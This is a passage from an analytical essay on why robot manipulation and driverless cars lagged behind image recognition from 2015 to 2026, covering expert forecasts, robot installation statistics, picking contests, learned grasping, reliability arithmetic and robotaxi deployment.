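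Popular forecasts were cruder. In September 2017, a MarketWatch story predicted that robots would take half of existing jobs in 10 to 20 years. Its chart showed the number of US grounds and maintenance workers falling from 1 million to 50,000. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called these claims "ludicrous". Brooks (2017) counted no robots working in those jobs and no realistic demonstrations. The forecast's deadline is between 2027 and 2037, but it reflects the mood of the time. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalled that around 2018 people feared that truck driving, and even all manual labor, was about to disappear.

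The robot industry's international federation expected much less. In 2016 it forecast that the number of industrial robots in use would rise from about 1.6 million at the end of 2015 to 2.6 million in 2019. The actual number in 2019 was about 2.7 million. Extending the existing trend, without allowing for a sudden jump, gave nearly the right answer.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

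Dated forecasts of specific tasks test expert opinion better than any of these. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) collected some in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. They asked about 32 milestones, putting each to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

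Some respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within set numbers of years. For each person i, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve F_i(t), the probability that machines succeed within t years, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

The median forecast is the t at which F(t) reaches 0.5. Four of the forecasts concern physical work or movement:

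| Milestone | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | 5.6 years, about the start of 2022 | Missed |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with non-specialized robot hardware | 8.4 years, late 2024 | Missed |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a human driver | By 2027 | Not yet due |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years, early 2028 | Not yet due |

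The laundry forecast missed by a wide margin. Late in 2022, SpeedFolding, one of the fastest research systems, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far fewer than a shop assistant can. Robots that used general-purpose AI models to fold many kinds of clothing came two years later. No robot could build an arbitrary LEGO set by the forecast date. Driverless trucks began carrying freight on a Texas highway in 2025. This is a start on the third milestone, but it covers only a small part of a truck driver's job. The race requires no hands, unlike the laundry and LEGO tasks, so success there would be little evidence of whether robots can do paid manual work.

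Respondents disagreed with one another and were uncertain. Only 30 people answered the laundry question and 35 the LEGO question, and a median of 5.6 years means the group gave an even chance that it would take longer. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, a logically similar question, they gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The survey was not a forecast that robots would take over most manual labor by the 2020s.

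Roboticists were only slightly more cautious than machine-learning researchers about when machines would match people across the board. Grace and colleagues compared their own median of 2057 with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI experts said 2061 and roboticists 2065.

The survey's forecasts for mathematics erred in the opposite direction and were too late. Respondents expected machines to equal the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, after 33.8 years, or around 2050. They expected machines to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals after 43.4 years. AI won Olympiad gold medals in 2025 and proved open conjectures in 2026. Respondents had also expected machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best Putnam entrants, but the Putnam milestone came first.

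The experts, who had just watched image recognition succeed, misjudged by decades which abilities were close, rather than simply being too optimistic about AI. This is another reason to doubt confident claims that only one ability is missing.

Respondents to the same survey gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of first doing them all better and more cheaply. 29% thought it likely or quite likely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Many of those who expected laundry-folding robots by 2022 must therefore have doubted a fast takeoff, so their error about laundry does not count against people who believed in one for other reasons.

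### The doubters

Some people saw the problem at the time. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, described a program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do this also knows how babies are built and where in the picture this one is. We are used to inferring such competence from a single performance, which usually works for people but fails for the program. The program might give the same label to a collage of baby parts, and its output wouldn't help a robot work out where to reach to pick the baby up. Brooks compared those who expected general abilities to follow to people who see a more efficient car engine and conclude that warp drives are near.

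Part of this criticism was out of date within about three years, by which time networks could outline each object in a picture. Brooks had said that work of this kind was under way. His point about robots remained true for longer, because a machine still can't work out how to support a baby's head from the baby's outline.

In June 2016 a robotics conference held a workshop on whether skeptics of deep learning were right. McCormac (2016), in *Overview*, reports that Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in robot learning, asked the 150 to 200 people present who was skeptical, and about 5 to 10 raised their hands. Even they mostly accepted deep learning as a useful tool. John Leonard, who works on robot navigation, said he had been a skeptic until five months earlier, when he saw a system that steered a car directly from camera pixels.

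The vote was about whether deep learning was worth using, so it does not show that the field expected capable robots soon. The same people discussed serious obstacles. Walter Scheirer showed that the best networks could fail badly on pictures that were blurred or partly covered in ways that hardly trouble a person. He blamed the talk of "super-human" vision on poor measures. Participants also discussed where robots would get training data. A common answer was to begin in simulation, and Raia Hadsell of DeepMind described the "reality gap" that a system must then cross to work on a physical arm.

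The sharpest disagreement was about safety. The panelists thought nobody could test every situation a robot might meet, so regulators would have to accept a set failure rate, such as a number of crashes per million miles. Nicholas Roy of MIT wanted something closer to aviation, where engineers work from explicit models of the machine. Abbeel hoped a network could, within about five years, signal when it was no longer able to interpret its surroundings. The workshop's speakers and organizers later turned these concerns into the 2018 paper by Sünderhauf and colleagues.

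Brooks also made dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. He expected a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, no earlier than 2028. For a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, he expected no laboratory demonstration before 2025 and no deployment before 2028. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that none of these had appeared. He saw no improvement in widely used robot hands in 40 years, though suction grippers had become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles.

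Brooks concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. This is a good record, but a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to satisfy, since it comes true if nothing happens. His 2018 predictions about robot hands held up well, but he was less reliable on software. In 2017 he pointed out that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student after one month of classes, and he took this as a sign that AI was far from being able to improve AI. Language models surpassed that level within a few years.

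### Installations since 2015

Factories worldwide installed about 250,000 industrial robots in 2015. They installed 542,076 in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Installations rose to more than 600,000 in 2025, according to the federation's September 2026 release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The number in use reached 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier.

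This is strong growth of about 9% a year, but it continues an earlier trend. Annual installations had also roughly doubled in the decade before 2015, from about 120,000 in 2005. If solving image recognition had caused a sudden jump in installations, growth should have sped up at some point after 2015, but there was no clear acceleration.

Most of the increase took place in one country:

| Industrial robots installed | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
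|---|---|---|---|
| China | about 69,000 | about 295,000 | 354,000 |
| Rest of the world | about 185,000 | about 247,000 | about 247,000 |

China accounted for about four fifths of the growth over the decade and nearly all of it in 2025. Outside China, annual installations rose by only a third in ten years, or about 3% a year. The United States installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before but still below its record. Japan's installations fell by 19% to 36,219, and South Korea's have stayed around 31,000 a year since 2019. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that installations in the European Union fell by 11%.

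This pattern is hard to explain by a missing capability. Trained networks and cameras are available in Germany and Japan as well as in China, so a technical breakthrough should have raised demand in all three countries. Differences in industrial policy, investment and manufacturing growth fit the figures better. The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's national robotics strategy in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

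Three familiar industries installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025: electronics (96,400), car making (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700). Engineers in these industries can mostly control the lighting, fix the position of parts and have robots repeat the same movement thousands of times. A robot that handles parts in known positions gains much less from image recognition than one that has to find a mug in a cluttered kitchen.

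### What a wave would have looked like

Nobody agreed in advance on how many robots would count as a wave, so any threshold chosen now is open to dispute. For comparison, Brooks notes that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for a complex technology. If annual robot installations had grown that fast from 250,000 in 2015, they would have reached about 3.3 million in 2023. The actual number was about 540,000. If installations had instead doubled every three years, they would have reached about 2.5 million in 2025, four times as many as factories installed.

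We can also judge robot adoption by the share of work robots do. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. With 5 million robots in use, this implies roughly 330 million employees. Even if each robot did the work of three people, which is a generous assumption, all of them together would do the work of 15 million people. That is less than 5% of the work done by the 330 million employees, and manufacturing is the sector where robots are most common. South Korea has 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, so factories can use far more of them, but it was already among the leaders before 2015.

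Installation counts don't measure improvements in what each robot can do. A 2025 robot with a good camera can handle parts that its 2015 counterpart could not, and the federation credits advances in AI, machine vision and sensing with widening the range of jobs that robots can do profitably. Better vision may well have helped keep growth at 9% when it would otherwise have slowed, and the counts can't rule this out. But they show no sudden, broad jump in the use of factory robots, and the federation doesn't expect one soon. It forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year.

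The expectation of a boom held up better outside factories. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24% from the year before. This category includes machines that clean floors, assist surgeons and move goods. The largest group was transport and logistics robots, with 117,000 units, many of which work in warehouses and hospitals. Better perception helps these robots find their way among people and obstacles. But most of them carry loads that a person or another machine has put on them, so they don't need hands.

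## Grasping and handling objects, 2015 to 2021

From 2015 on, researchers in manipulation (grasping, moving and using objects through physical contact) connected the new image-recognition networks to robot arms and tested what the arms could pick up. Some people thought grasping, the first step, was already solved. The roboticist Gill Pratt had said so in a 2012 keynote. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris et al., 2016) traces this confidence partly to tests in which a robot lifts a single object from an open table.

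### Picking products from a shelf

A warehouse worker can pick about 400 products an hour from shelves with few errors. In 2015 Amazon invited researchers to build robots for a simplified version of this job. At the first Amazon Picking Challenge, in Seattle, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 requested products from a shelf's 12 bins without human help. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance, from a box of crackers to a single spark plug, and the organizers packed the bins much more loosely than a real warehouse would.

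A team from the Technical University of Berlin won, picking ten correct products and one wrong one. The other 25 teams picked 26 correct products in total, and about half of all teams scored nothing. Many problems were mundane. One robot wound its vacuum hose around its own arm because its planning software did not account for the hose. The rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag, which changed how it looked to the cameras. One team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the overhead lights.

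The Berlin robot, which had no fingers, picked up objects with suction, as did seven of the other 12 teams that scored. If a pump lowers the pressure inside a round suction cup 4 centimeters across by half an atmosphere, the outside air presses the cup and the object together with about 63 newtons, enough to hold about 6 kilograms. The cup needs only one fairly smooth surface, whereas two fingers have to reach opposite sides of an object and line up. Suction therefore let teams avoid much of the grasping problem, though it works badly on things like a wire-mesh pencil cup and gives a robot little control over what it is holding.

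When Correll and colleagues surveyed the teams afterward, perception came out as the hardest part of the job, just ahead of grasping. Most teams had recognized products by color, and many had matched shapes or image features to stored models. Someone looking for a single bottleneck in 2015 therefore had good reason to choose recognition.

The next winner had largely solved the recognition problem. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, trained an image network on about 20,000 pictures of that year's 39 products, then on about 500 pictures of products in the actual shelf and box. The network found the products almost flawlessly, in 150 milliseconds. But the robot's success depended on where the products were. It moved 11 of 12 from an open box to the shelf in just over seven minutes, but took almost fifteen to get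 only 9 of 12 off the shelf.

| Winner | Task | Result | Products per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2015 | Take 12 from a shelf | 10 in 20 min | 30 |
| Delft, 2016 | Take 12 from a shelf | 9 in 14 min 45 s | 37 |
| Delft, 2016 | Move 12 from a box to a shelf | 11 in 7 min 10 s | 92 |
| Cartman, 2017 | Store 16, then pick 10 to order | 14 stored and 9 picked in 27 min | 51 |

Hernandez and colleagues reported that their robot handled about 100 products an hour, which fits the easier task. At the shelf, the winning rate rose only from 30 to 37 an hour, although the 2016 bins were more cluttered. The Delft software treated any contact with the shelf or other products as a collision to avoid. This ruled out many grasps in a full bin, and sometimes two products blocked each other so that the robot could take neither. The team concluded that a reliable picker has to touch its surroundings,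 so its gripper needs to flex and sense force. Reflective packaging also spoiled the depth measurements, so the robot could identify a product without detecting exactly how it lay.

In 2017 the organizers made recognition harder again by revealing half of the products only 45 minutes before each run. An Australian team won with Cartman, a robot that moved along straight rails like a crane. The team took seven photographs of each new product and retrained its image network in about half an hour (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, *Cartman*, 2017). It also put scales under the boxes so the robot could check a product's identity by weight.

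Cartman then ran for 7.2 hours on 17 products. It made 863 attempts (120 an hour), of which 622 succeeded (86 an hour). In 168 of the 241 failures, the gripper never got hold of the product. Poor recognition caused 27.6% of these. In 54.6%, the robot had identified the product correctly and could reach it, but the grasp failed. In the rest, the product was blocked or out of reach.

These figures allow a rough version of the test proposed earlier, which asked whether a robot with perfect vision would still drop the mug. Eliminating all 46 or so recognition failures would have raised the success rate from 72% to 77%. Fixing the grasps that failed on correctly identified, reachable products would have raised it to 83%. Recognition was clearly no longer the main problem, although the split is not exact. Some of the other 73 failures, such as lifting a product of the wrong weight, may also have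 come from poor recognition, and one pair of scissors accounted for 40% of the failed grasps.

The three contests fit a process with many bottlenecks, in which people fix one stage and then start complaining about the next. They can't show how much of the improvement came from vision, because the rules, products and robots changed every year.

### Learning to grasp from many attempts

Most contest robots chose their grasps by rules that engineers had written. Another approach was to train a network on a very large number of examples, as had worked for images. At Google, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, using a group of 6 to 14 robot arms that became known as the arm farm. One of the four researchers was Alex Krizhevsky, after whom AlexNet is named.

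Over two months, the robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of metal bins. The robots labeled the results themselves by checking whether their fingers had stopped before closing completely, which meant they were holding something. To detect thin objects as well, each robot compared pictures of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it held.

The network took a camera image and a possible gripper movement, and estimated the probability that the movement would end in a successful grasp. The software scored 64 random movements, kept the best six, sampled 64 more that resembled those, and chose a movement after three such rounds. It did this two to five times a second, so the arm could correct its course when an object rolled away.

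On new objects the system failed 20% of the time, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system and 43% for a network that used one image and did not adjust during the reach. When the robot had to empty a bin, training on all the data instead of about an eighth of it cut failures from 47.5% of attempts to 17.5%. But all the training data came from flat surfaces and one type of gripper, so Levine and colleagues did not expect the network to work on shelves or on a very different robot.

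Real grasp attempts are slow, so Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) computed the training data for *Dex-Net 2.0* instead. They placed digital models of 1,500 objects on a virtual table and used the physics of force and friction to work out which grasps would hold even if the gripper was slightly out of position. This gave them 6.7 million examples, each pairing a possible grasp with a depth image, which records distances instead of colors. A real two-fingered robot using the trained network succeeded in 93% of attempts on eight known objects and 80% on ten new ones.

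They also tested a method that first identified the object, matched it to a stored 3D model and looked up a grasp calculated for that model. It succeeded 95% of the time on the known objects but only 52% on the new ones. Dex-Net needed no object labels for simple grasping, which counts against the idea that poor image classification was what held robot arms back. But Dex-Net handled only rigid objects lying alone on a table, and its robot could lift no more than 250 grams. It tended to fail when the depth camera missed a thin part, or when a finger bumped into the object on the way down.

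Neither system planned preparatory moves, such as pushing an object away from a wall before grasping it. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, made this possible with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of labeled answers. The robot received a reward of 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing. A network learned to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. In simplified form, the rule is

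Q(s, a) = r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that grabbing an upright ketchup bottle works half the time and grabbing one lying down works 90% of the time. Knocking the bottle over earns no immediate reward, but with γ at 0.9 its value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.5 for grabbing at once. The robot should therefore knock it over first. The trained robots learned to do this, and to let go and try again when an object began to slip.

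Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours. The network trained on these attempts succeeded on 87% of its attempts with unfamiliar objects, and on 96% after training on another 28,000 attempts made using its latest version. The arm farm's older method reached 78% on the same test. When a robot had to empty a bin of 28 unfamiliar objects, its success rate fell from 88% over the first 20 attempts to 76% over all 30, because the last objects were often small and stuck in corners. It emptied the bin within 30 attempts in only two of five runs.

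The 96% also measures a narrow skill. The robot could choose which object to pick up, and it didn't have to put the object anywhere in particular or do anything with it. The network also needed more information than a picture provided. In one comparison, success rose from 53% to 70% when the network was also given the gripper's height and whether it was open.

Learning systems also began to match conventional ones in industry. Cameron (2018), in *Deep Learning*, reported that the companies Preferred Networks and Fanuc had trained a robot to pick steel cylinders from a bin with 90% accuracy. This was about as accurate as a system that experienced operators had tuned by hand, so the benefit was saving the operators' time.

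Such results made people optimistic. Ken Goldberg, who had worked on Dex-Net, said in MIT Technology Review's *This is how the robot uprising finally begins* (2018) that "we've made very little progress" in 35 years of grasping research, but that the field was now "poised to make a big leap forward". But *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) still listed learning to grasp among the most significant open problems in robotics.

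### A Rubik's cube in a robot hand

A simple gripper can pick things up and put them down, but it can't easily turn an object in its grasp. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt at OpenAI to do this with a five-fingered hand. An existing program worked out which faces to turn, which left the robot to sense the cube and move it without dropping it.

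They trained the networks entirely in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand and cube exactly, so their software kept varying the simulated conditions and widened the range of variation as the networks improved. A network that has practiced with many different simulated hands and cubes may then treat the real ones as just another variation.

The real hand relied on a lot of outside equipment. It sat in a cage with three cameras, and a motion capture system tracked its fingertips. In some experiments the cube had built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces, because these were hard to read from camera images. Parts of the hand kept breaking, and the team worked with the manufacturer to strengthen them. One redesign made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times longer.

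OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest ones, which take 26. The result was impressive because practice in simulation had carried over to a very difficult physical task, but the skill was specific to one object in one cage.

### Why the ImageNet recipe did not carry over

Image classification had advanced by combining a known kind of network with a very large set of labeled examples. In the arm farm, failures fell steadily as the data grew, which suggests that the same approach also works for robots, but getting the data was the difficult part.

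People had already put billions of photographs on the web, and ImageNet's builders only had to collect and sort them. Nobody had been recording the forces and finger movements people use to wash dishes. Videos show such actions, but not how hard the hand pressed. Recordings of robots' attempts are also harder to reuse than photographs, because they depend on a particular arm, gripper and camera. Even Google's arms, which started with the same hardware, wore down differently over the months.

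Grasping is also unusually easy to practice, because the robot can judge its own success and drop the object back into the bin for the next attempt. A robot learning to crack eggs would need a new egg each time, a person to clean up, and some way to tell whether there was shell in the bowl. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* contrasts this with language models, which can attempt a math problem repeatedly using only computing power. Robots need real time for each attempt and can break things when they fail.

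Simulation avoids these problems, but it is least accurate at modeling contact, which manipulation depends on. Software can predict quite well how an arm will swing through empty air, but a tiny difference in friction or shape can decide whether a cup slides, tips over or stays put. To simulate a Rubik's cube, Akkaya and colleagues had to model 26 small visible pieces that press against one another, bend slightly and snap into line. A cube is still simple compared with a wet towel or a bag of rice.

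### How small errors grow

Robots can also learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's next movement from the camera image. This is like image classification with movements as the labels, except that each error affects the images that follow. If the robot moves its arm slightly wrong, its next camera image changes too. After a few such errors, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is even more likely to go wrong.

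Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed this problem in 2010. Suppose a task has T steps, the robot makes an error with probability e at each step, and it never gets back on track after its first error. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains, the expected number of bad steps is then

T × e + (T − 1) × e(1 − e) + … + e(1 − e)^(T − 1)

The first term is the chance of an error at the first step times the T steps it would spoil. The second is the chance that the first error comes at the second step times the T − 1 steps that remain, and so on. As long as errors are rare, the sum is close to e × T² / 2. Ross and Bagnell proved that the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about e × T², so it can grow with the square of the task's length.

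For example, suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second during a 20-second task (T = 200), with a 0.1% chance of error at each decision (e = 0.001). If it could recover from each error immediately, it would average 0.2 bad steps per task. If it can never recover, it has an 18% chance of going wrong at some point and then loses about half the task on average, for an expected total of about 19 bad steps. Doubling the length of the task raises the expected total to 0.4 with immediate recovery, and to about 71, nearly four times as many, with no recovery.

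Ross and Bagnell also showed that plain imitation can't avoid this squared growth in the worst case, according to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). But many real mistakes are recoverable. A robot that misses a cup can usually reach for it again, as the arm farm and QT-Opt robots did. Researchers can also let the robot drift off course and have a person demonstrate what to do from there. This can help in tasks where the robot can recover, though *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that even having an expert on call doesn't help in the worst case.

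### Hands or control

Robots may also have been clumsy because their hands were poor. Inference Magazine quotes a comparison from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand, the type OpenAI used for the cube, could carry 4. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while another robot hand had 17 touch sensors and one made by Unitree had 94. Touch sensors had not improved nearly as much as the cameras robots used.

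These numbers don't measure how much strength or touch a given job requires. Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, is more informative because it adds human control while leaving the robot's gripper weak and almost without a sense of touch. If a person can do a job this way, the arm and gripper are good enough for it, and the robot lacks the control to do it alone. If the person fails, the hardware may be inadequate, or the controls may be awkward to use.

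People have done quite a lot by steering simple robot arms. Around 2008, researchers at Stanford released videos of a person steering PR1, a two-armed robot with plain grippers, to tidy a living room. Surgeons have operated on patients through the da Vinci robot since about 2000. For most of that time its instruments gave them almost no sense of touch, so they learned to judge force by watching the tissue move. One reader of Inference Magazine, recalling an old video of a steered robot folding sheets and clearing a table, argued that people can learn to use almost any such robot within hours.

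No autonomous robot between 2015 and 2021 could tidy an unfamiliar living room, so for many household chores software was probably a tighter limit than hardware. The evidence from teleoperation is fairly weak, though. Videos tend to show the attempts that went well, and teleoperated robots usually work slowly. The da Vinci is also an expensive machine designed for one kind of work. Teleoperation shows that certain hardware can do a job, but not that it is fast or durable enough for anyone to pay for the work.

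In a survey of teams from the first picking contest, 15 of the 25 that responded said that human-like hands were not on the critical path to wide use of autonomous robots. Inference Magazine is less optimistic about the hardware. It predicts that perfect software would make today's robots useful for some jobs, but that doing all human physical work would require much better touch sensors and artificial muscles. These positions are compatible, because software could have been the first limit for sorting parcels and tidying rooms, with hands as the next limit for work that needs more strength or a finer touch.

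### Skills that nearly everyone has

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that evolution has been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Reasoning therefore seems harder to us than picking up a cup because we are much worse at it.

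Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, also argued on the group's podcast that if people differ little in a skill, evolution has probably optimized it, so human level should be hard for machines to reach. People differ enormously at chess. Erdil estimated that chess programs needed about 100,000 times more computing to go from average club level to world champion level. Traits that evolution has optimized, such as how much food a person needs, vary far less. His colleague Matthew Barnett applied the argument to handling objects. Almost everyone can use a fork or put together IKEA furniture, and practice mostly makes people faster.

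Erdil described this as a tendency with exceptions, and image recognition is a large one. Nearly everyone can recognize a mug, and eyes have been evolving for longer than hands. By his argument, recognition should have been among the last skills to be automated, but networks matched a well-practiced person on ImageNet three years after AlexNet. Almost everyone can also speak fluently, and language models became fluent before robots could fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. The web had plenty of photographs and text but no comparable record of how people use their hands. Differences in available data therefore explain the order of events better than evolution does, although evolution may explain why so many people expected handling objects to be easy.

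Even in 2018, at the height of the optimism, Pieter Abbeel told MIT Technology Review that anyone who completely solved manipulation would probably have built something close to human-level intelligence. If he was right, manipulation is too large to be a single bottleneck, because solving it would mean solving most of the rest of AI as well.

### Two projects end

OpenAI gave up robotics research in 2020, a year after its Rubik's Cube project. Its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba said in 2021 that AI makes enormous progress where data is plentiful, and that a lack of data had held the robotics work back. He saw data as the one thing robots were missing, the way people had seen image recognition in 2015.

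Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its Everyday Robots project going for longer. The project's robots wiped tables and sorted waste in Google's offices. Alphabet closed it in early 2023 while cutting costs, and said that some of the staff and technology would move to Google's research division, where researchers had already begun connecting the robots to language models.

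## Reliability, and the test case of driverless cars, 2015 to 2026

A robot that clears a table can fail because it sees badly, has clumsy fingers, or presses too hard. A driverless car has fewer ways to fail, because it needs vision and steering but no hands, and most of its job is to avoid touching things. The machinery is good enough, since people drive the same cars. Most driverless taxis also carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so they don't have to infer distances from pictures. If better image recognition was all that machines lacked in 2015, cars should have been among the first to benefit.

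By 2015 test cars could already drive well most of the time. Engineers then spent years making failures rare enough that nobody had to sit behind the wheel. That delay shows how long reliability can take even when a machine doesn't have to handle objects. The comparison with robots is imperfect because laws also held cars back, and because a car's mistakes can kill, so it has to be far more reliable than most robots.

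### What another nine is worth

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In a warehouse, the number of nines determines how many robots one person can look after. Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour over an eight-hour shift, or 4,800 picks, and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. At 99% success, the robot fails 48 times and takes up 96 of the person's 480 minutes, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.9%, it fails about five times, and one person can look after 50.

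| Success rate | Failures per shift | Robots per person | Chance of 100 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 480 | 0.5 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 48 | 5 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 4.8 | 50 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.5 | 500 | 99% |

A human picker handles about 400 products an hour, so this robot does the work of one and a half people. At 90% success it also keeps two people busy fixing its mistakes, so the warehouse would do better without it. Its payoff threshold, the success rate at which it breaks even on labor, is about 92.5%. In practice one person can look after fewer robots than the table suggests, because failures come at random and several robots may need help at once.

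The last column applies to long tasks in which any error spoils the result. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). To complete 99% of such tasks, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time. A robot that notices its errors and tries again can be less reliable at each step.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

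A failed pick wastes two minutes, but a driving error may kill someone, and fatal errors are too rare to measure easily. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. By contrast, an image-recognition network with a 3.57% error rate makes thousands of errors on 100,000 test pictures, so researchers can measure its reliability in an afternoon.

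Two researchers at the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 what this means for testing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the probability R that a car gets through a mile without a failure. The chance that it gets through n miles is R^n. To show with confidence C that a car is at least as reliable as R, testers need a run of n miles without a failure, where

C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

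To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. At the time, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

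Ordinary crashes and injuries are much more common, so developers can learn something useful about them from a few million miles. They can also test in simulation. But a new version of the software may make new mistakes, so it is unclear how many of the old miles still count.

The same formula explains why demonstrations misled people. A flawless 20-mile ride shows, at 95% confidence, only that the car fails less often than once every seven miles. The passenger will probably think the car is much more reliable than that.

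### Promises and withdrawals

In December 2015 Elon Musk told Fortune that Tesla would have "complete autonomy" in about two years. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, and a month later Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. All of these forecasts failed. They came from companies with cars, rides or shares to sell, so they are weaker evidence of what experts believed than the 2016 survey of researchers.

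Google had some reason for confidence. In October 2015 it sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin alone in a car with no steering wheel. But the project, by then called Waymo, did not open a service without safety drivers to the public until October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Ford gave up on its own venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

Waymo's main American rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a woman there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi project in December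 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

Cruise also relied heavily on people. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car and that remote staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. Even if Vogt's figure is fairer, Cruise still had more workers than cars, so it had not yet saved much labor.

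### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo grew quickly once its cars could operate without a driver. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that a million a week by early 2026 was likely if that growth continued. But growth slowed, and Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). By late October, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities.

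The newest detailed figures cover California, where companies must report to the state's utilities commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record and 50% more than a year earlier, but only about 8% above the previous weekly peak in April. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until late July, and rides had fallen over the summer.

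Waymo's fleet is still small. The company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its interim target is 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service also seems far from profitable. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though Hong notes that the division also contains other businesses.

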